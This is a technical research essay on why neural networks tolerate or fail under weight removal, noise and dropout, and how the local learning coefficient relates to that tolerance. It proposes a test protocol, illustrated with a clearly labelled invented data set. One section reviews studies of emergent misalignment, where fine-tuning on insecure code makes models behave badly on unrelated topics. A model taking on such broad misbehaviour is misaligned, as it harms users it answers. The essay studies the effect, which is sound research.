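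Critical experts produce extremely large values at a few positions in the model's internal state, and these values reach nearly all later layers. According to Su and colleagues, the values sustain attention sinks, which are tokens on which attention heads place much of their attention. Removing the experts eliminates the large values and disrupts attention throughout the model. The experts are therefore a bottleneck, like the single unit that receives input from a layer of identical units.

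Random removal usually misses such bottlenecks. Removing 1 percent of Qwen3's experts at random has about a 3 percent chance of including at least one of the three critical ones, and removing 10 percent has a 27 percent chance. An ablation curve averaged over a few random orders could therefore look smooth until one order happens to remove a critical expert.

### Why noise does not reveal these failures

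Adding noise moves a network a long way through parameter space by changing every weight a little, whereas deleting one weight moves it a shorter distance by changing only that weight. For example, adding noise at a scale of 0.003 to OLMo-1B's 1.28 billion parameters would move the model a distance of about 107, though each weight would typically change by only 0.003. Deleting a weight of 0.83 would move the model about 1/129 as far but change that weight about 277 times as much as the noise typically would.

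Curvature shows how little the noise would reveal. The rise in OLMo-1B's perplexity corresponds to an increase of 8.2 in its loss. Assume for simplicity that a single weight of 0.83 causes all of this, and that the loss rises with the square of the change. The noise then raises the loss by

8.2 × (0.003/0.83)² ≈ 0.0001

through that weight. It would take about a thousand equally critical weights to raise the average loss by even 0.1. Real losses do not stay quadratic over such a large change, but the model's tolerance of noise clearly says little about a few steep directions.

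Subramanian and colleagues' training experiments suggest that changing a model along these directions can harm it even when no weights are deleted. Training only OLMo-1B's 100 largest weights lowered its accuracy from 60.7 percent to 25.3 percent. Training 4,096 randomly chosen weights instead, in the layers that contain most of the largest ones, raised accuracy from 60.7 percent to 64.2 percent.

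A few narrow directions barely affect the volume or average curvature of a region that is wide in billions of others. If some of those narrow directions line up with single weights or experts, a network in such a region can still fail a targeted removal test. The hypothesis is therefore more plausible for the average damage from random removals than for the worst damage from any one removal.

### Deleting and swapping layers

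Removing an entire layer often harms a model less than removing a single critical weight. Each layer in a transformer, the standard design for language models, adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, so deleting one layer leaves the outputs of earlier layers in place.

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that deleting any single layer except the first, which was crucial, barely raised perplexity. Earlier researchers had found the same pattern in image networks with residual connections, even those trained without dropping layers, but not in convolutional networks without these connections. Some of the tolerance therefore comes from the architecture rather than from the solution that training found.

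Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted layers and swapped adjacent ones. Without further training, the altered models kept 72 to 95 percent of their original prediction accuracy, and models with more layers tolerated the changes better.

Swapping two layers can move a model far in parameter space. If each layer has 200 million unrelated weights with a typical size of 0.02, the swap moves the parameters by about 566, more than twice the length of the noise vector at a scale of 0.003 for Qwen2.5-7B. If the model still works after the swap, there is a working setting at that distance, though perhaps in a separate low-loss region. A model that keeps only 72 percent of its accuracy is outside the original region under any strict tolerance.

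*No Free Swap* (2026) compared two tests of whether layers are redundant and found that they can disagree. Replacement copies one layer's weights into another's position to test whether the first can perform the second's function. Interchange swaps the two layers to test whether their order matters. For some models, the choice of test changes which layers one would prune. In Llama-3.1-8B, interchanging adjacent layers always changed the output less than replacing one with the other, but deleting the layers chosen by either test reduced performance by the same amount.

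The evidence on model size is also mixed. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) argues that compression does more damage as language models grow, whereas Chen and colleagues found that larger models tolerate more random noise. Both findings can be true, because compression does not change parameters in random directions. If they are, a family of models would rank in opposite orders for robustness to noise and robustness to compression.

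### Self-repair

When an experimenter removes an attention head, later components often compensate for part of its contribution, an effect researchers call self-repair. Suppose a model scores the correct answer 5 points above the main alternative, and one head directly contributes 2 of those points. If removing the head reduces the gap by only 0.5 points, later components have restored the other 1.5.

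*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found self-repair across whole attention layers, even in models trained without dropout. *Copy Suppression* (2023) examined the name-completion task on which Li and Janson tested optimal ablation. When three heads that copy the right name to the output were removed, two heads that normally suppress repeated names accounted for 39 percent of the repair. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured self-repair on a million tokens of general text. Many heads in later layers of Pythia-1B showed partial self-repair.

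More recently, *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* separated three causes of self-repair: weaker suppression of the right answer, larger contributions from other components, and the effect of the final normalisation layer. In GPT-2 XL, with ten heads removed, the three together restored 0.97 of the lead, and other components supplied 0.51 of that. Self-repair also occurred in Pythia-410M when the experimenters kept the heads but reduced the precision of their weights to 4 bits each. It can therefore affect tests that only disturb weights, as well as tests that delete units.

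*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that much apparent repair is opposition already present in the intact model. Suppose a head contributes 1 to the right answer and a later head always subtracts 0.4 times that contribution. Removing the first head also removes the subtraction, so the answer loses only 0.6. The later head seems to have repaired 0.4 of the damage, but it still subtracts 0.4 times whatever the first head contributes.

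In the example, halving the first head's contribution halves the apparent repair, so small changes near the solution already show the later head's effect. But a backup head that becomes active only when the first head has lost more than half its signal does not affect the curvature. Removal then causes less damage than the curvature predicts, so a successful removal makes the region around the solution look flatter than it is.

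If a model still performs well after a zero ablation, the ablated parameter setting is a working solution, even if self-repair maintains the performance. But the result does not show that the layer contains copies of the removed unit.

The amount of repair also depends on which heads are removed. *Conditional Co-Ablation*, a 2026 study of backup heads, tested 16 sets of three heads, chosen from 5,000 random sets because they matched a known circuit in depth and in the damage their removal caused. Removing these sets did not activate the backup heads that removing the circuit did. One successful removal therefore does not establish a model's general tolerance.

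### Normalisation layers

A normalisation layer rescales the residual stream to a standard size before each component reads it. Removing one contribution can therefore change the strength of all the others. If removing the head that contributes 2 to a lead of 5 shrinks the stream by 20 percent, the normalisation layer multiplies the remaining contributions by 1.25, and the lead becomes 3.75 instead of 3. This restores 0.75 without any other component changing its output.

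Rescaling does not explain all self-repair. *Conditional Co-Ablation* held the normalisation factors fixed and found that the known backup heads kept about 80 percent of the growth in their importance.

Normalisation can also make damage worse. If a stream of 1,000 numbers contains one value of 1,000 and the rest are 1, its root mean square is about 31.6, and a layer that divides by this shrinks each ordinary number to about 0.03. Removing the huge value lowers the root mean square to about 1, so the ordinary numbers come out roughly 32 times larger. Reducing the huge value by 1 percent makes them only about 1 percent larger, so the effect of a small disturbance is a poor guide to the effect of full removal. This rescaling may add to the damage when a model loses the source of its extreme values.

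### General and narrow fine-tuned solutions

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as insecure code, can make it behave badly on unrelated questions, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. Researchers can use it to compare two solutions to the same training task, a general one in which the model behaves badly across many topics and a narrow one in which it does so only on the topic of the training data.

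Soligo, Turner and colleagues made this comparison and reported that the general solution was more stable under perturbation and required a smaller change in the model's weights. Only the first finding concerns the size of the region, because perturbation shows how the loss changes around a solution. The second concerns efficiency, meaning how far training must move the weights to reach a given loss. The efficient circuits in grokking have a similar advantage, but a solution that requires a smaller weight change does not necessarily have a wide region around it.

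In a simple model, efficiency has the opposite effect. Suppose the loss is (kθ − 1)², where θ is the change in one weight and k is its effect on the output. A general solution with k = 1 needs a change of 1, and a narrow one with k = ⅓ needs a change of 3. Noise with standard deviation σ raises the general solution's loss by σ² and the narrow one's by σ²/9. If the noise is instead proportional to each solution's change in weight, both losses rise equally.

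Greater efficiency therefore does not fully explain greater stability, at least in this model. The choice of noise scaling matters, because noise proportional to the weight change disturbs the narrow solution more in absolute terms. Neither reported advantage involves removing units, so the comparison does not test whether the more stable solution would also survive ablation better.

Chen and colleagues also examined emergent misalignment, moving Qwen2.5-7B in two directions derived from gradients on insecure and secure code examples. The model's safety score fell sooner in the insecure direction, while its general knowledge held up for about the same distance in both. This test measures how far the original model can move in each direction, whereas Soligo, Turner and colleagues compared the regions around two finished solutions.

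In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule for one narrow fine-tuning task to try to reach alternative solutions. They found no strong run that fitted the training data at least as well and kept better behaviour elsewhere. This is consistent with training favouring the general solution, but it could reflect efficiency, region size or the limited range of schedules.

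The behaviour also depends on incidental features of the data. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few well-behaved examples seemed to reverse misalignment almost at once. Differences in response length explained most of this effect. After the experimenters equalised the lengths, the models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. Comparisons of general and narrow solutions therefore need to match response lengths, because a difference in stability might otherwise come from the format of the training examples.

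## How to design and interpret a test

If the hypothesis is right, networks with a lower LLC should lose less performance when an experimenter removes units. Testing this requires measuring both the LLC and the effect of removing units on the same networks. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) came close in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*. They estimated the LLC at many points during the training of Pythia language models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and compressed the same models in several ways.

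One way was quantization, which rounds every weight to one of a limited number of values. For each model, they found the smallest number of values that kept the loss within 0.5 of the original. Models with a higher LLC needed more values, and the relation was close to linear over selected stretches of training (R² of at least 0.98). Their theory predicts that the LLC is linear in the bits per weight, which is the logarithm of the number of values, but over a narrow range this is hard to distinguish from a linear relation with the number of values itself.

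Removing units gave less usable results. Urdshals and colleagues set the weights of randomly chosen attention heads to zero and retrained the models for 1,000 steps, but the resulting curves were so rugged that the researchers did not compare them with the LLC.

### A proposed protocol

This protocol is a proposal based on the earlier results, not an established method. It uses addition modulo 53, a task on which a single network, trained on the same data throughout, first memorises and later generalises. The starting point is the setup of Salah and Yevick, who trained on half the pairs with the AdamW optimiser, a learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 1.

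The proposal changes the loss to squared error, which can reach its minimum at finite weights, and the network to two hidden layers of 256 ReLU units, because a formula already gives how much dropout in the last hidden layer raises the loss. A pilot run is needed to confirm that this version still groks. If the memorising phase is too short, larger starting weights should lengthen it, since Salah and Yevick found that the delay grew almost linearly with the scale of the starting weights.

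1. Train 40 networks from different random starts, without dropout, and save checkpoints throughout.
2. From each run, pick one memorising and one generalising checkpoint with nearly equal training loss. Count and report the runs that never generalise.
3. Train both checkpoints briefly without weight decay until the loss stops falling, and confirm that test accuracy has not changed.
4. Remove units from the first hidden layer, from none to all, and record the loss on the training pairs. Use 20 random orders and one targeted order that always removes the unit whose loss does the most damage at that point.
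5. Measure the rise in loss under test-time dropout at p = 0.1 and p = 0.5, with at least 200 masks at each rate.
6. Estimate the LLC of the same checkpoints.

Step 3 matters because weight decay holds a network at a point where the loss itself could still fall, which can make the LLC estimate negative. The targeted order in step 4 takes 32,896 evaluations per checkpoint, which is feasible for a network this small. The experimenter should record every curve both with and without rescaling the remaining units, because rescaling can change which network looks more tolerant.

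All 80 checkpoints have the same width, because wider networks tolerate removal better regardless of what they have learned. They are matched on training loss, so every curve starts at the same height. They are trained without dropout, so training has not directly rewarded the tolerance being tested.

### Which ablation to use

Zero ablation suits the main measurement because it moves the network to a single point in parameter space. But Li and Subramani point out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a model. In *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024), zero ablation was so aggressive that a reduced model had to keep more components to perform well.

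Repeating the removals with mean ablation shows how much of the damage comes from losing a constant that the next layer's biases could supply. The mean should be computed over the training inputs, because the loss on those inputs determines the low-loss region.

Li and Janson prove that optimal ablation, which substitutes the best constant, gives a lower bound on the average damage from any replacement that ignores the current input. They approximate this constant by starting from the mean and improving it with gradient descent.

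The choice of replacement value also affects which units look important. Li and Janson ranked the components in a name-completion test using each ablation method, then compared those rankings with one from a more careful intervention that replaced the names but kept the rest of the sentence. The rank correlation was 0.907 for optimal ablation, 0.825 for mean ablation and 0.590 for zero ablation. A targeted ablation curve should therefore use the same replacement for choosing units and for removing them.

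Li and Janson measure damage by how far the outputs move from the intact model's predictions. That suits their aim of interpreting the model, but a test of the low-loss region should compare outputs with the correct answers, as the training loss does.

### Calibrating the LLC estimates

According to Lau and colleagues, the step size is the sampler's most important setting. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* describes a practical way to choose it, which is to try a grid of step sizes and values of nβ on a few checkpoints and look for a plateau where the estimate barely depends on the step size. For this test, the grid should cover both memorising and generalising checkpoints, because a setting that works for one kind may fail for the other.

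Lau and colleagues also suggest a numerical check for plain SGLD. Some exact samplers accept each step with a probability that falls when the step causes large numerical errors. Lau and colleagues calculate this probability for about one step in twenty, without rejecting any steps, and recommend an average of 0.9 to 0.95. In their guide, they advise increasing the step size if the average is lower. This is probably a slip, because they also explain there that steps that are too large cause numerical errors.

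The loss during sampling should level off before the experimenter starts to average it. Lau and colleagues warn that if the loss is still rising, even slowly, the result can be a serious underestimate. The tether that holds the sampler near the solution has no standard strength. Lau and colleagues recommend values of 1 to 10 but used 100 for a language model, while *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* used 0.01.

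In their ResNet18 experiments, Lau and colleagues calibrated the sampler once for each set of comparisons and kept its settings fixed. They removed the few negative or diverging estimates by hand. An experimenter comparing two kinds of solution should report how many estimates failed for each kind, since removing failures mostly from one kind could create or hide a difference between them.

The errors Hitchcock and Hoogland found can also exaggerate a real difference, because plain SGLD underestimates the lowest coefficients and the RMSProp version overestimates higher ones.

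Rankings are less sensitive to such errors than differences are. Hitchcock and Hoogland also measured how often each sampler ranked two networks correctly, and the RMSProp version did so more reliably than plain SGLD over a wider range of step sizes. The theoretical maximum is half the number of parameters, so an estimate far above that means that sampling has failed.

### Controls for other explanations

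**Random moves of the same length.** A network may tolerate the removal of a unit only because the unit's outgoing weights are small, so that removing it barely changes the parameters. To check this, the experimenter moves all the parameters in a random direction, by the same distance as the ablation, and compares the damage from the two changes.

In the ten-unit example, removing network A's working unit raises the loss by 1, while a random move of the same length raises it by about 0.55. In network B, removing a unit raises the loss by 0.01, and a random move of the same length raises it by about 0.005. Removal does roughly twice as much damage as a random move in both networks, so the hundredfold difference in removal damage between the networks comes from the length of the move rather than the shape of the region.

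Urdshals and colleagues ran into a similar problem when they added noise to language models. Models with a higher LLC generally tolerated less noise when it was proportional to each weight. The relation was more complicated when the noise was the same size for every weight. They attribute this to changes in weight size during training.

A network's tolerance of dropout may depend on how its solution lines up with individual units. Where the architecture permits, the experimenter can instead apply dropout to randomly rotated combinations of the units' outputs.

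For a last hidden layer with m units, a single output and squared error, the average result over all rotations has a simple form. If v lists the outgoing weights and h the units' outputs, dropout at p = 0.5 raises the loss by the data average of

(|v|²·|h|² + 2(v·h)²) / (m + 2).

This gives 1.0 for network A and 0.25 for network B, compared with 1.0 and 0.1 when dropout removes the units themselves. Rotation therefore reduces B's advantage from tenfold to fourfold. The remaining advantage comes from B's shorter vector of outgoing weights, because rotation doesn't change a vector's length.

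A network that fails after a removal may still be close to a setting of its other weights that works, and brief retraining can test for this. In the last hidden layer under squared error, ordinary least squares finds the best new outgoing weights in one calculation. In the first hidden layer, the experimenter could take 50 gradient steps on the remaining outgoing weights and record how far they move. The intact network should get the same 50 steps, because extra training alone may lower its loss.

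Long retraining would erase the differences the test is meant to measure. In Meyes and colleagues' VGG-19 experiments, accuracy just after filters were removed varied by up to 30 percentage points depending on which filters they were, but one pass of retraining eliminated nearly all of this variation. The final loss should also be averaged over the full training set. Urdshals and colleagues used the lowest training loss during their 1,000 steps, which may partly reflect an easy batch.

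### Splitting a unit into copies

The controls so far compare different ways of disturbing a network. A more direct test changes the network's redundancy without changing the function it computes. The experimenter replaces one unit with k copies, each with the same incoming weights and bias as the original but with the outgoing weights divided by k. Together, the copies send the next layer exactly what the original unit sent.

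Suppose a unit is split into k copies, each making 1/k of the original contribution. If the output is linear in the unit's contribution and the network fits perfectly under squared error, removing one copy raises the loss by 1/k² as much as removing the original unit. For example, if removing the original unit raises the loss by 0.16, removing one of four copies raises it by 0.01. Removing all four raises it by 0.16 again, which is a useful check on the code.

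The original unit's contribution to the increase in loss under dropout falls by a factor of k rather than k², because there are now four units. Removing any one of them raises the loss by 0.01, and these increases add up to 0.04.

Splitting normally makes the layer wider, which confounds comparisons of the LLC. If the layer has idle units, the experimenter can overwrite them with the copies and keep the width fixed, but must still re-estimate the LLC. It stays at ½ in the linear ten-unit example, but ReLU copies whose weights diverge can together compute functions that a single unit cannot, which may change the LLC.

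If splitting makes a network far more tolerant but barely changes its LLC, then tolerance can change without a change in the region. Splitting can also be reversed, since two ReLU units whose incoming weights and biases differ only by a positive factor can be merged into one without changing the output.

### The decisive comparison

The hypothesis needs more than a correlation between tolerance and the LLC, because redundancy could produce one. The decisive question is whether the LLC still predicts the dropout cost once the sum of squared unit contributions is known. Let dᵢ(x) be the change in the network's output on input x when unit i alone is removed. The sum is

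S = average over the training inputs of Σᵢ dᵢ(x)².

In the last hidden layer, dᵢ(x) is unit i's contribution to the output. If u units contribute equally to the output, S is the average squared output divided by u, so doubling u halves S. In a network that fits perfectly under squared error, S also equals the sum of the damage from all single-unit removals, so measuring S takes only one evaluation per unit.

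Dropout increases the loss by approximately p/(1−p)·S. This formula is exact for the last hidden layer under squared error, so the LLC cannot improve the prediction there, and a result showing that it does points to an error in the code. In the first hidden layer, removing several units together can switch later ReLU units on or off in ways that single removals do not predict, so the LLC could carry extra information.

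The experimenter fits

dropout cost = a + b·S + c·LLC

across the training runs. A clearly positive c means that networks in narrower regions suffer more from dropout than their redundancy predicts. If c is close to zero and its margin of error is small, the dropout test reads redundancy. A wide margin leaves the question open.

Memorising and generalising checkpoints need separate fits, because if the two kinds differ in both tolerance and the LLC, pooling them produces a correlation even when the two measures are unrelated within each kind. Training time could similarly confound the strong correlations that Urdshals and colleagues found. Their LLC estimates rose steadily during training, and the number of values needed for quantization looked much the same plotted against training step as against the LLC. Anything else that changed steadily during training would also have correlated with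 both.

Networks that differ only in their random initialization may vary too little in LLC for this comparison. Lau and colleagues trained the same digit classifier 80 times and found that its LLC varied remarkably little. If the LLC varies as little in the pilot runs, the experimenter could train networks at several learning rates, with the same number of runs at each, and compare only networks trained at the same rate.

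Noise in the LLC estimates also pushes c towards zero, so each checkpoint needs several sampling chains to measure that noise. Even a true c of zero would not prove that the region has no influence, because larger regions might make redundant solutions easier for training to find, and S would then already include the effect. In that case, dropout could still rank similar networks by their LLC, but not networks whose redundancy someone had changed by splitting units.

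### Masks and training runs

The standard error of the average loss over a sample of masks is the standard deviation of the loss between masks divided by the square root of the number of masks. With 200 masks and a standard deviation of 0.3, the standard error is 0.3/√200, or about 0.02, and halving it takes 800 masks.

Testing a network with more masks gives a more precise estimate for that network but little information about others. Suppose an experimenter trains ten networks, tests each with 200 masks, and finds that the true performance loss from dropout varies across networks with a standard deviation of 0.1. The average loss over the ten networks then has a standard error of about 0.032. Using 20,000 masks per network would reduce this only slightly, to just under 0.032, but training ten more networks would reduce it to 0.023. Treating the 2,000 masks as independent observations would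 give 0.007, less than a quarter of the correct value.

The sample size is the number of independent training runs. Two checkpoints from one run share a starting point and most of their history, so they are paired observations, not independent ones. Units within a network are not independent either. Meyes and colleagues studied whether units whose weights changed more in training were more important. They trained 20 further networks and calculated the correlation within each one, as well as over all 400 units together. Two networks departed from the general trend on one of the two correlation measures.

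With 40 runs, the correlation between the LLC and the drop in performance under dropout, controlling for S, must exceed about 0.32 to differ significantly from zero at the 5 percent level. Detecting a weaker correlation would take more runs.

### Reading the four outcomes

In the following table, a tolerant network has a lower dropout cost than a matched network, and an extended region has a lower LLC.

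| Result | Reading | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerant, extended region | Agrees with the hypothesis, but copied or idle units could explain both | Test whether the LLC predicts dropout cost after allowing for S, and compare random with targeted removal |
| Tolerant, narrow region | The units are redundant or have small outgoing weights, although the solution needs precise parameters | Merge copied units and repeat the test, then compare random moves of equal length |
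| Fragile, extended region | The flat directions do not line up with units, or a few units are essential | Retrain briefly after removal, and repeat dropout in a rotated basis |
| Fragile, narrow region | Agrees with the hypothesis, but unsuitable replacement values or a lack of redundancy could explain the fragility | Repeat with mean and optimal ablation, then split the most important units |

The hypothesis is about a tendency across networks, so a single pair of networks doesn't refute it by falling in either of the middle rows or confirm it by falling in the first or last row.

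### An invented data set

This example uses invented numbers for eight generalising checkpoints, each from an independent run. The protocol recommends more runs, but using eight makes the arithmetic easy to follow.

For run 1, the intact network has a loss of 0.001. Its loss averages 0.121 under 200 dropout masks at p = 0.5, an increase of 0.12. The standard deviation across masks is 0.07, which gives a standard error of 0.005. The loss increases from removing each of the 256 units separately sum to S = 0.10. During LLC sampling with nβ = 2,000, the loss averages 0.071, so the LLC estimate is 2,000 × (0.071 − 0.001) = 140.

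| Run | S | LLC | Dropout cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 140 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 160 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 160 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 180 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 180 | 0.30 |
| 6 | 0.30 | 200 | 0.33 |
| 7 | 0.40 | 200 | 0.43 |
| 8 | 0.40 | 220 | 0.41 |

The results at first seem to support the hypothesis. The correlation between the LLC and the dropout cost is 0.91, and a network whose LLC is 20 higher has a dropout cost about 0.087 higher on average.

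But S rises along with the LLC. The runs form four pairs, and the two runs in each pair have the same S but LLCs that differ by 20. Moving from the lower to the higher LLC changes the dropout cost by −0.02, +0.02, +0.03 and −0.02. The average change is 0.0025, far below 0.087. Fitting the equation with both S and the LLC gives the same 0.0025 for an LLC difference of 20, with a 95 percent interval from −0.024 to 0.029.

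Noise in the LLC estimates could mask part of the effect. Suppose repeated chains show that each estimate has a standard error of 5, or a variance of 25. After allowing for S, the estimates have a standard deviation of about 10, or a variance of 100, so noise accounts for a quarter of the remaining variance. Correcting for this raises the upper limit from 0.029 to about 0.039, which is still less than half of 0.087. Most of the original relation must therefore come from S.

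Splitting units provides a further check. In run 8, the first hidden layer has 40 working units and 216 idle ones. The experimenter copies each working unit into three idle ones and divides the outgoing weights of all four by four. The intact loss and the width stay the same. S falls from 0.40 to 0.10 and the dropout cost falls from 0.41 to 0.11, while the LLC estimate is 217, within the noise of the original 220.

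The altered network now tolerates dropout about as well as runs 1 and 2, although its LLC is still higher than that of any other run. In these invented networks, dropout tolerance measures redundancy. A dropout test would have ranked the eight original networks roughly by their LLC, but it would have wrongly placed the altered one among those with the most extended regions.
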